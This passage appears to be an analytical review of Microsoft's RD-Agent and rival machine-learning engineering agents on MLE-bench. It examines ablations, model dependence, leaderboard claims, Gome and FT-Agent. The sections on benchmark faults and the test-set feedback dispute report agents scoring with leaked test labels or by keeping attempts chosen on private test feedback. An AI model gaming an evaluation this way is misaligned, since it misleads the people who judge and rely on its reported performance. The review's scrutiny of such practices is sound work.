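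| RD-Agent, May | o1-preview | 24 | V100 | 22.4% |
| RD-Agent, May, one trace | o3 + GPT-4.1 | 24 | V100 | 22.5% |
| RD-Agent, May, two traces | o3 + GPT-4.1 | 24 | V100 | 24.0% |
| RD-Agent, October | o3 + GPT-4.1 | 12 | V100 | 29.7% |
| RD-Agent, October | GPT-5 | 12 | V100 | 35.1% |
| ML-Master, official | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | A100 | 29.3% |
| ML-Master, rerun | o3 + GPT-4.1 | 12 | V100 | 18.2% |
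| ML-Master, rerun | GPT-5 | 12 | V100 | 16.9% |

The 35.1% is the average of three runs, which earned 27, 26 and 26 medals. Excluding hardware, calls to GPT-5 cost about $21 per competition, or just over $1,550 for all 75. Two thirds of that was spent on development.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether RD-Agent would benefit from reading what human competitors had written. They collected notebooks and forum discussions from 85 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench, and the program retrieved the most relevant ones after analysing each task. With this material, the score fell from 35.1% to 32.0%. The decline came from the Low competitions, where the rate dropped from 68.2% to 54.6%. The rate stayed the same on Medium and rose from 22.2% to 26.7% on High, though that rise amounts to two extra medals in 45 attempts.

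The group thinks this is because GPT-5 already knows the standard techniques, so the retrieved material mostly distracts it, but they didn't test that directly. If they are right, the model may also have learned from public discussions of the benchmark's own competitions. Chan and colleagues checked for this with GPT-4o, but their result can't rule it out for GPT-5.

### What each component contributed

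In a set of ablations, Yang and colleagues replaced one component at a time with a simpler version, using GPT-5 throughout:

| Version | Any-medal rate | Medals per run | Loops per competition | Loops that improved the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35.1% | 26.3 | 45.9 | 41.1% |
| No dynamic planning | 26.7% | 20 | 48.4 | 39.4% |
| No adaptive exploration | 25.3% | 19 | 19.4 | 40.0% |
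| One-step reasoning | 26.7% | 20 | 55.3 | 23.0% |
| No shared memory | 32.0% | 24 | 44.0 | 40.9% |
| No sample-based debugging | 24.0% | 18 | not given | not given |
| Simpler evaluation | 30.7% | 23 | not given | not given |

Each altered version ran only once, but the full system's three runs give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. It won a medal every time in 21 competitions, never in 43, and sometimes in the other 11. If those outcomes are independent, a single run's total will typically differ from the average by about two medals. Removing planning, adaptive exploration, the reasoning pipeline or sample-based debugging lowered the total by six to eight medals, which is too many to attribute to chance. Simplifying memory or evaluation lowered it by only two or three, which could easily be chance.

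The choice of tasks also favours the full system. To test the research components, Yang and colleagues ran only the 40 competitions in which RD-Agent, AIDE or ML-Master had already won a medal, and counted the other 35 as failures. This didn't lower the full system's score, because it had won no medals in those 35, but a simpler version got no credit for any medal it might have won there. The paper is inconsistent about whether the tests of debugging and evaluation used the same 40 competitions.

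Without parallel branches, the agent completed 19 loops per competition, down from 46. Some of its loss in performance therefore comes from running fewer experiments, and would occur even if branching were no better as a way to search. The reasoning result is easier to interpret because the agent completed more loops with one-step reasoning than the full system did, but a much smaller share of them led to an improvement.

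RD-Agent lost few medals by choosing the wrong final submission. In one full run, it won medals in 34.7% of competitions, and picking its best solutions with hindsight would have raised that to 37.3%, or two more medals.

### Design or model

Yang and colleagues attribute RD-Agent's lead to the framework's design, "not merely model selection". Their main evidence is the rerun of ML-Master, which scored less than half as high as RD-Agent with the same model, GPU and time limit.

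However, ML-Master's score was 12 points below its official result, which it achieved with a different model, a faster GPU and three times as many processors. The rerun doesn't show which of these differences caused the drop. If it was the hardware, the comparison mainly shows that RD-Agent works better on a slow machine, where debugging on a small sample is especially useful. ML-Master may also have been a poor fit for OpenAI's models, since it did almost as badly with o3 and GPT-4.1.

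RD-Agent's score depends heavily on the model it uses. In one comparison, it scored 18.6% with GPT-4.1 alone, 25.3% with o3 alone, and 29.3% with the two together. In the main experiment, it scored 35.1% with GPT-5. The 16.5-point difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is nearly as large as the 18.2-point gap between RD-Agent and ML-Master when both use GPT-5.

Comparing the two versions of RD-Agent gives better evidence for the design. The May version scored 22.5% in 24 hours with one trace, and the October version scored 29.7% in 12 hours. Both used o3 and GPT-4.1 on the same type of machine, so the gain of about seven points probably came from changes to the agent. Microsoft's project page lists an interim version with the same models at 30.2%.

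Some of those changes may work better on these 75 competitions than on new ones. Chan and colleagues set aside seven other competitions for development so that developers wouldn't tune their agents on the test tasks. Yang and colleagues say they combined the best-performing design choices but don't mention using those seven competitions to find them.

Elaborate agent designs may also become less useful as models improve. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared four newer open-source agents with a minimal one on 30 MLE-bench tasks, giving each the same model, hardware and time. The minimal agent was a single long session in which the model could edit files and run commands. With frontier models, none of the four did better than the minimal agent. One had a higher average with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, but the margins of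 error for the medal rates overlapped. RD-Agent wasn't in the test. Its planning and staged reasoning clearly helped GPT-5 in 2025, but a newer model might do much of that planning and reasoning without being prompted.

### "Top-performing" and the benchmark's faults

The October abstract describes RD-Agent as the top-performing machine learning engineering agent, but the paper's appendix lists InternAgent, which it classes as closed-source, at 36.4% in the same 12 hours. InternAgent did better on Medium competitions (26.3% versus 21.1%) and RD-Agent on Low ones (68.2% versus 62.1%). Overall, the two were about equal, with a difference of one medal in 75 competitions. RD-Agent had the highest score among the open-source agents in the paper.

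Small differences like this mean little when agents use different models, machines and time limits. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) reports that OpenAI has paused new leaderboard submissions, partly to make results more comparable.

MLE-bench also has faulty tasks, which its maintainers list publicly. In random-acts-of-pizza, agents predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, but the data includes the giver's name, which reveals the answer. In hubmap-kidney-segmentation, agents mark structures in kidney images, and files supplied with the test images make a near-perfect score trivial to get. RD-Agent with GPT-5 won a medal in both competitions in all three runs.

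RD-Agent averaged 26.33 medals in 75 competitions. Without these two competitions, the any-medal rate is (26.33 − 2) / 73, or 33.3%, so the leaks could have added at most about two points. No published evidence shows that RD-Agent used them. It could have done so accidentally in the pizza competition, because a prediction model trained on every available column would use the giver's name. RD-Agent won no medals in the other two tasks where the maintainers list leaks, gesture recognition and smartphone location.

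According to the same list, the top and median scores are almost identical in three competitions, so a tiny improvement can decide a medal. Yang and colleagues compared RD-Agent with ML-Master in detail on one of these, the Jigsaw competition on detecting toxic comments. RD-Agent won bronze, while ML-Master finished slightly above the median. RD-Agent's code was more specialised. It used a training objective suited to rare labels and shortened long comments by cutting the middle, whereas ML-Master used standard methods for both. Because the scores were so close, however, the medal doesn't show that these refinements improved the predictions much.

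## Later agents, follow-up systems and the claim to automate research, late 2025 to 2026

Other agents soon overtook RD-Agent on MLE-bench. In an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain, RD-Agent ranks fifteenth with 35.1%. The top entry, Disarray, combines four language models and scored 77.8%. The maintainers mark it for known leakage, meaning its developers reported that it used leaked test labels. The best entries without that mark, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, scored 61.3%. Only three of the fourteen entries above RD-Agent have public source code.

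In June 2026 Microsoft Research still claimed on its project page that RD-Agent "currently leads" the benchmark, which was long out of date. The highest score in the table below the claim is 30.2%, dated August 2025 on the leaderboard. Two higher scores have earlier dates there, 31.6% for AIRA-dojo and 34.2% for Neo. Those may not be the dates when the teams published their results, so RD-Agent could have led for a while in 2025.

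*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Johns Hopkins University, reports the highest score without test-set feedback. It describes an agent that keeps a list of problems that may be limiting its performance, with possible solutions and a confidence score for each. The agent scored 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference is four medals (53 versus 57), so chance could account for much of it.

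This selection of results shows how much the conditions vary:

| Agent | Backend model | Hours | GPU | Any-medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | V100 | 35.1% |
| InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | A800 | 36.4% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 2 × RTX 4090 | 56.4% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | A100 | 56.0% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 2 × H100 | 62.7% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | A100 | 70.7% |
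| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | A100 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | A100 | 76.0% |

Running time alone can make a large difference, as PiEvolve's score rose from 52.0% in 12 hours to 61.3% in 24 with the same models. RD-Agent had 12 hours, an old GPU and a 2025 model, and neither the leaderboard nor Chen and colleagues' table includes an RD-Agent result with a model newer than GPT-5. Its low rank therefore doesn't show how much of the gap between it and higher-ranked agents comes from its design.

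### The dispute over test-set feedback

Some agents also received information about their test scores while they were still working. With that information, an agent can keep whichever attempt earned a medal. This could raise its score a lot. In the original MLE-bench tests, AIDE's score doubled when the best of eight attempts counted.

In a GitHub discussion in February 2026, the user AtrixTang argued that an agent optimising against the private test set is fitting an answer key, not solving the problem. AtrixTang agreed that teams should publish their code but thought this didn't make the method valid.

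The maintainers later moved Disarray to a separate table because of test-set feedback, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026). The team behind Orze, another agent, submitted these results in May, although OpenAI had paused new entries on 24 April. The team declared that Orze had received no signals from the test set.

Outsiders can't check agents whose code is private, so separating the entries doesn't settle the matter. Chen and colleagues leave out submissions that used test-set feedback, but their table still includes Kapso, at 50.7%, which stops as soon as the official grader reports a medal and so can't replace a winning solution with a worse one. The leaderboard doesn't mark any of RD-Agent's entries for leakage.

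The list of tasks can also vary. Orze's 90.9% is for 20 medals in 22 Low competitions, but the team left out the New York taxi competition, where Orze had no medal, and counted Spaceship Titanic, where it had gold but which isn't on the official list. With the official 22, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

### Gome: reasoning in place of tree search

The Microsoft group released its own follow-up, Gome, in the RD-Agent repository. In *Reasoning as Gradient*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that most competing agents waste information. They run a solution, reduce the outcome to a score, and use the score to decide which branch of a search tree to extend. The error messages, training curves and logs could also show the agent what to change.

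Gome takes its vocabulary from gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A gradient shows how to adjust a model's numbers to reduce its error. Momentum carries over the direction of earlier adjustments, and distributed training spreads the work across several machines. Gome has a counterpart for each:

- **Gradient:** the backend model examines the latest results, diagnoses what is holding the solution back, and proposes a specific change.
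- **Momentum:** a shared "success memory" stores each accepted idea with its feedback and its effect on the score. Ideas that resemble past successes get higher ratings.
- **Distributed training:** four traces run in parallel and share this memory. Each must start from a different idea.

In each loop, Gome runs the current solution and checks it in three steps. A fixed rule checks the output format. The backend model then looks for leakage and overfitting, and finally judges whether the idea had its intended effect. If the model accepts the solution, Gome adds the idea to its success memory.

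To find the next idea, Gome begins by analysing the task and gradually shifts to its own results. It calculates a weight from the number of accepted attempts *s* and rejected attempts *f* in the trace:

λ = max(0, 3 − ⌊(3s + 2f) / 8⌋)

At λ = 3, the model uses only the task and the current best solution. Once λ reaches 0, after eight successes or twelve failures, the model uses only feedback. At values in between, it uses all three.

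The model rates ideas on the same five criteria as RD-Agent, with weights of 0.4 for impact, 0.2 each for fit to the problem and novelty, and 0.1 each for feasibility and risk. A bold idea rated 9, 7, 8, 4 and 4 out of 10, in that order, would score 7.4 overall, while a safe one rated 5, 8, 3, 9 and 9 would score 6.0, because impact counts four times as much as feasibility. When there are several traces, the model makes the final choice itself, as in RD-Agent.

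The comparison with gradients is loose, because a true gradient is calculated from the function, while Gome's "gradient" is a language model's suggestion about what to try. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence is functional, with no guarantee of convergence. Their testable claim is that reasoning about feedback becomes better than tree search as models improve.

For this they built Gome-MCTS, which uses the same code but chooses what to extend by Monte Carlo tree search. From a solution *n*, it favours the action *a* with the highest value of

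U(n,a) = Q(n,a) + √N(n) / (1 + N(n,a))

where Q is the average reward so far and N counts visits. The second term gives rarely tried actions a chance. They ran Gome, Gome-MCTS and ML-Master with ten backend models, two or three times each:

| Backend model | Gome | Gome-MCTS | ML-Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
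| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.0% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 26.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 28.0% | 24.0% |

Tree search does better with the three weakest models and worse with the other seven. Its lead with the weakest models is only one or two medals per run, which is thin evidence that it wins there. Gome's lead with o3 and GPT-5 is more convincing, at four to five medals over the better alternative, averaged over three runs.

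However, Gome-MCTS has a flaw in how it rewards solutions when a lower score is better. An accepted solution with error *v* receives a reward of −tanh(v), and a rejected solution receives −1. An accepted solution with an error of 3 receives −0.995, almost the same as a rejected one, so in competitions with large error values the rewards barely differ between good and bad solutions. ML-Master, a separate program, also falls further behind as the models improve, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

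Pro² Agent first diagnoses problems and tests solutions, then tunes the settings with Monte Carlo tree search. Its results suggest that the two methods can work together.

### One result with two explanations

Gome's main result, 35.1% with GPT-5 in 12 hours on a V100, matches RD-Agent's result from October 2025. The scores for Low, Medium and High competitions also match, as do the cost of about $21 per competition and the share of loops that improved the solution, 41.1%. These are almost certainly the same runs, although Zhang and colleagues don't say so and leave RD-Agent out of their comparison tables.

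Gome's score therefore doesn't confirm RD-Agent's. The group has explained one set of runs twice, first by a framework of six components and then by reasoning that acts like a gradient. The two accounts overlap, since both systems diagnose problems, share ideas between traces and draw past ideas with nearly the same formula. But they disagree about which parts matter. The table gives the fall in the any-medal rate, in percentage points, when the group removed or simplified each part:

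| Part | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Shared memory | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Parallel traces | 9.8 | 2.7 |

Both papers provide evidence that structured reasoning helps, but parallel traces have the largest effect in the first and the smallest in the second. The tests weren't identical, and the later ones are stronger evidence because each was averaged over three runs, while the October tests were run once.

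The ML-Master baseline also changed. It scored 16.9% with GPT-5 in October and 24.0% in March with the same model, time limit and type of GPU, which cuts RD-Agent's lead from 18.2 points to 11.1. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the higher score. The October comparison was the main evidence that RD-Agent's design mattered more than its model, and it probably exaggerated RD-Agent's advantage.

The paper adds new results for Gome, which scored 40.4% with GPT-5 in 24 hours. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it scored 28.0% in 12 hours at $1.89 per competition, less than a tenth of the cost with GPT-5.

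Zhang and colleagues also studied 90 loops on one competition, to predict how RNA molecules degrade. In nine loops the validation score improved while the test score got worse, and Gome rejected six of these. The researchers write that an agent guided only by scores would have accepted all nine.

Their main example doesn't support this. A change to the training objective cut the validation error from 0.69 to 0.29 compared with the solution it was based on, but more than doubled the test error. Gome's printed reasoning includes a simple reason to reject the change: the best solution so far had a lower validation error, 0.26. An agent that only compared scores with the best so far would also have rejected it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many real improvements Gome rejected either, so the six rejections alone don't show that its judgement is reliable.

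In the same 90 loops, 31 updates succeeded. The model confidently proposed a wrong direction in 35 loops, and another 21 loops ran out of memory or time. Zhang and colleagues published the work in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

### Fine-tuning language models

The group also extended RD-Agent to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model to improve it in a particular field. *FT-Dojo* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, introduced a benchmark of 13 fine-tuning tasks in five domains and an agent for them, FT-Agent. The tasks share a store of raw data, a sandbox for running code, and a held-out evaluation.

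RD-Agent's *FT-Agent for LLM Fine-Tuning* guide describes a loop in which the agent prepares training data for a target benchmark, configures the training software, and does a quick check so that faulty runs fail early. The agent then trains and evaluates the model and uses the feedback to plan the next attempt.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, FT-Agent had the best result on 10 of the 13 tasks, ahead of general-purpose agents. It could recover from failures by using its earlier attempts but was weak at working out what had caused a result. The same group designed both the benchmark and FT-Agent, so an outside test would be more informative.

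Chen and colleagues compare agents on PostTrainBench, which pairs four base models with seven target benchmarks. FT-Agent didn't take part, but Pro² Agent, another specialised research agent, averaged 30.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.0 in OpenCode, a general coding tool, which suggests that a specialised design can help. But Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, made up for the lack of a specialised framework, scoring 41.8 in the general tool Claude Code. It had 10 hours on an H100, while Pro² Agent had 24 hours on an A100. The base models' own developers had fine-tuned versions that scored 51.1, well above every agent.

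### Does RD-Agent automate research?

Microsoft Research's project page calls RD-Agent's method the "first scientific research automation framework that supports linking with real-world verification". The page compares this method to the work of a data mining expert, who might suspect that a type of neural network can capture patterns over time, build one, test it on financial data, and learn from the result. The page doesn't date the claim or compare RD-Agent with other systems, so "first" is hard to assess.

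There is a good case for the rest of the description. RD-Agent chooses its own hypotheses and changes course when they fail, for dozens of loops without human help. It scores ideas by running experiments on real data, which usually reveals when a plausible idea doesn't work. The same basic loop has handled stock factors, Kaggle competitions and fine-tuning. Gome entered an open Kaggle competition on forecasting sales at Ecuadorian shops and finished in the top 15%. It built its solution from the raw data, while many of the leading public entries blended other people's predictions.

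"Real-world verification" here only means testing ideas on existing data, though. RD-Agent can't gather new observations, and its trading strategies have only run on past prices. Its internal score can also be misleading. In the sales competition, Gome's validation error was 0.318, but its leaderboard error was 0.431.

The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which question is worth asking or noticing that a metric measures the wrong thing. Kaggle tasks come with the question, the data and the measure of success fixed. In the finance version, users supply the market data and the backtest defines a good result. FT-Agent has more freedom because it selects and processes its own training examples, but it still works towards a given benchmark.

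Changing several things at once is a reasonable way to search for a better program, but even when the score improves, it teaches little about why. In the RNA example, Gome changed its measurement weighting, its treatment of noisy samples and its balancing of training batches in one step. Its review then listed several possible causes for the poor result without separating them. Pro² Agent's design is closer to a controlled experiment. It sets an expected improvement in advance, and a reviewing agent rejects code that changes more than one thing unless the extra change is necessary.

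Final scores also do not show how an agent worked. *TraceML* (2026) pairs successive versions of human and agent solutions to the same Kaggle-style tasks, which no earlier dataset had done. Researchers can therefore directly compare the intermediate decisions of humans and agents.

Research also builds on earlier findings, but RD-Agent falls short of its original aim of carrying lessons from one task to another, which was one of four research questions in the 2023 proposal. Stocker points out that RD-Agent saves its records to disk but has no way to search them across competitions, so users have to transfer the knowledge by hand. Stocker's June 2026 extension adds case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding and adapting the solution to an old one. It also replaces the cloud model with a small language model that can run locally.
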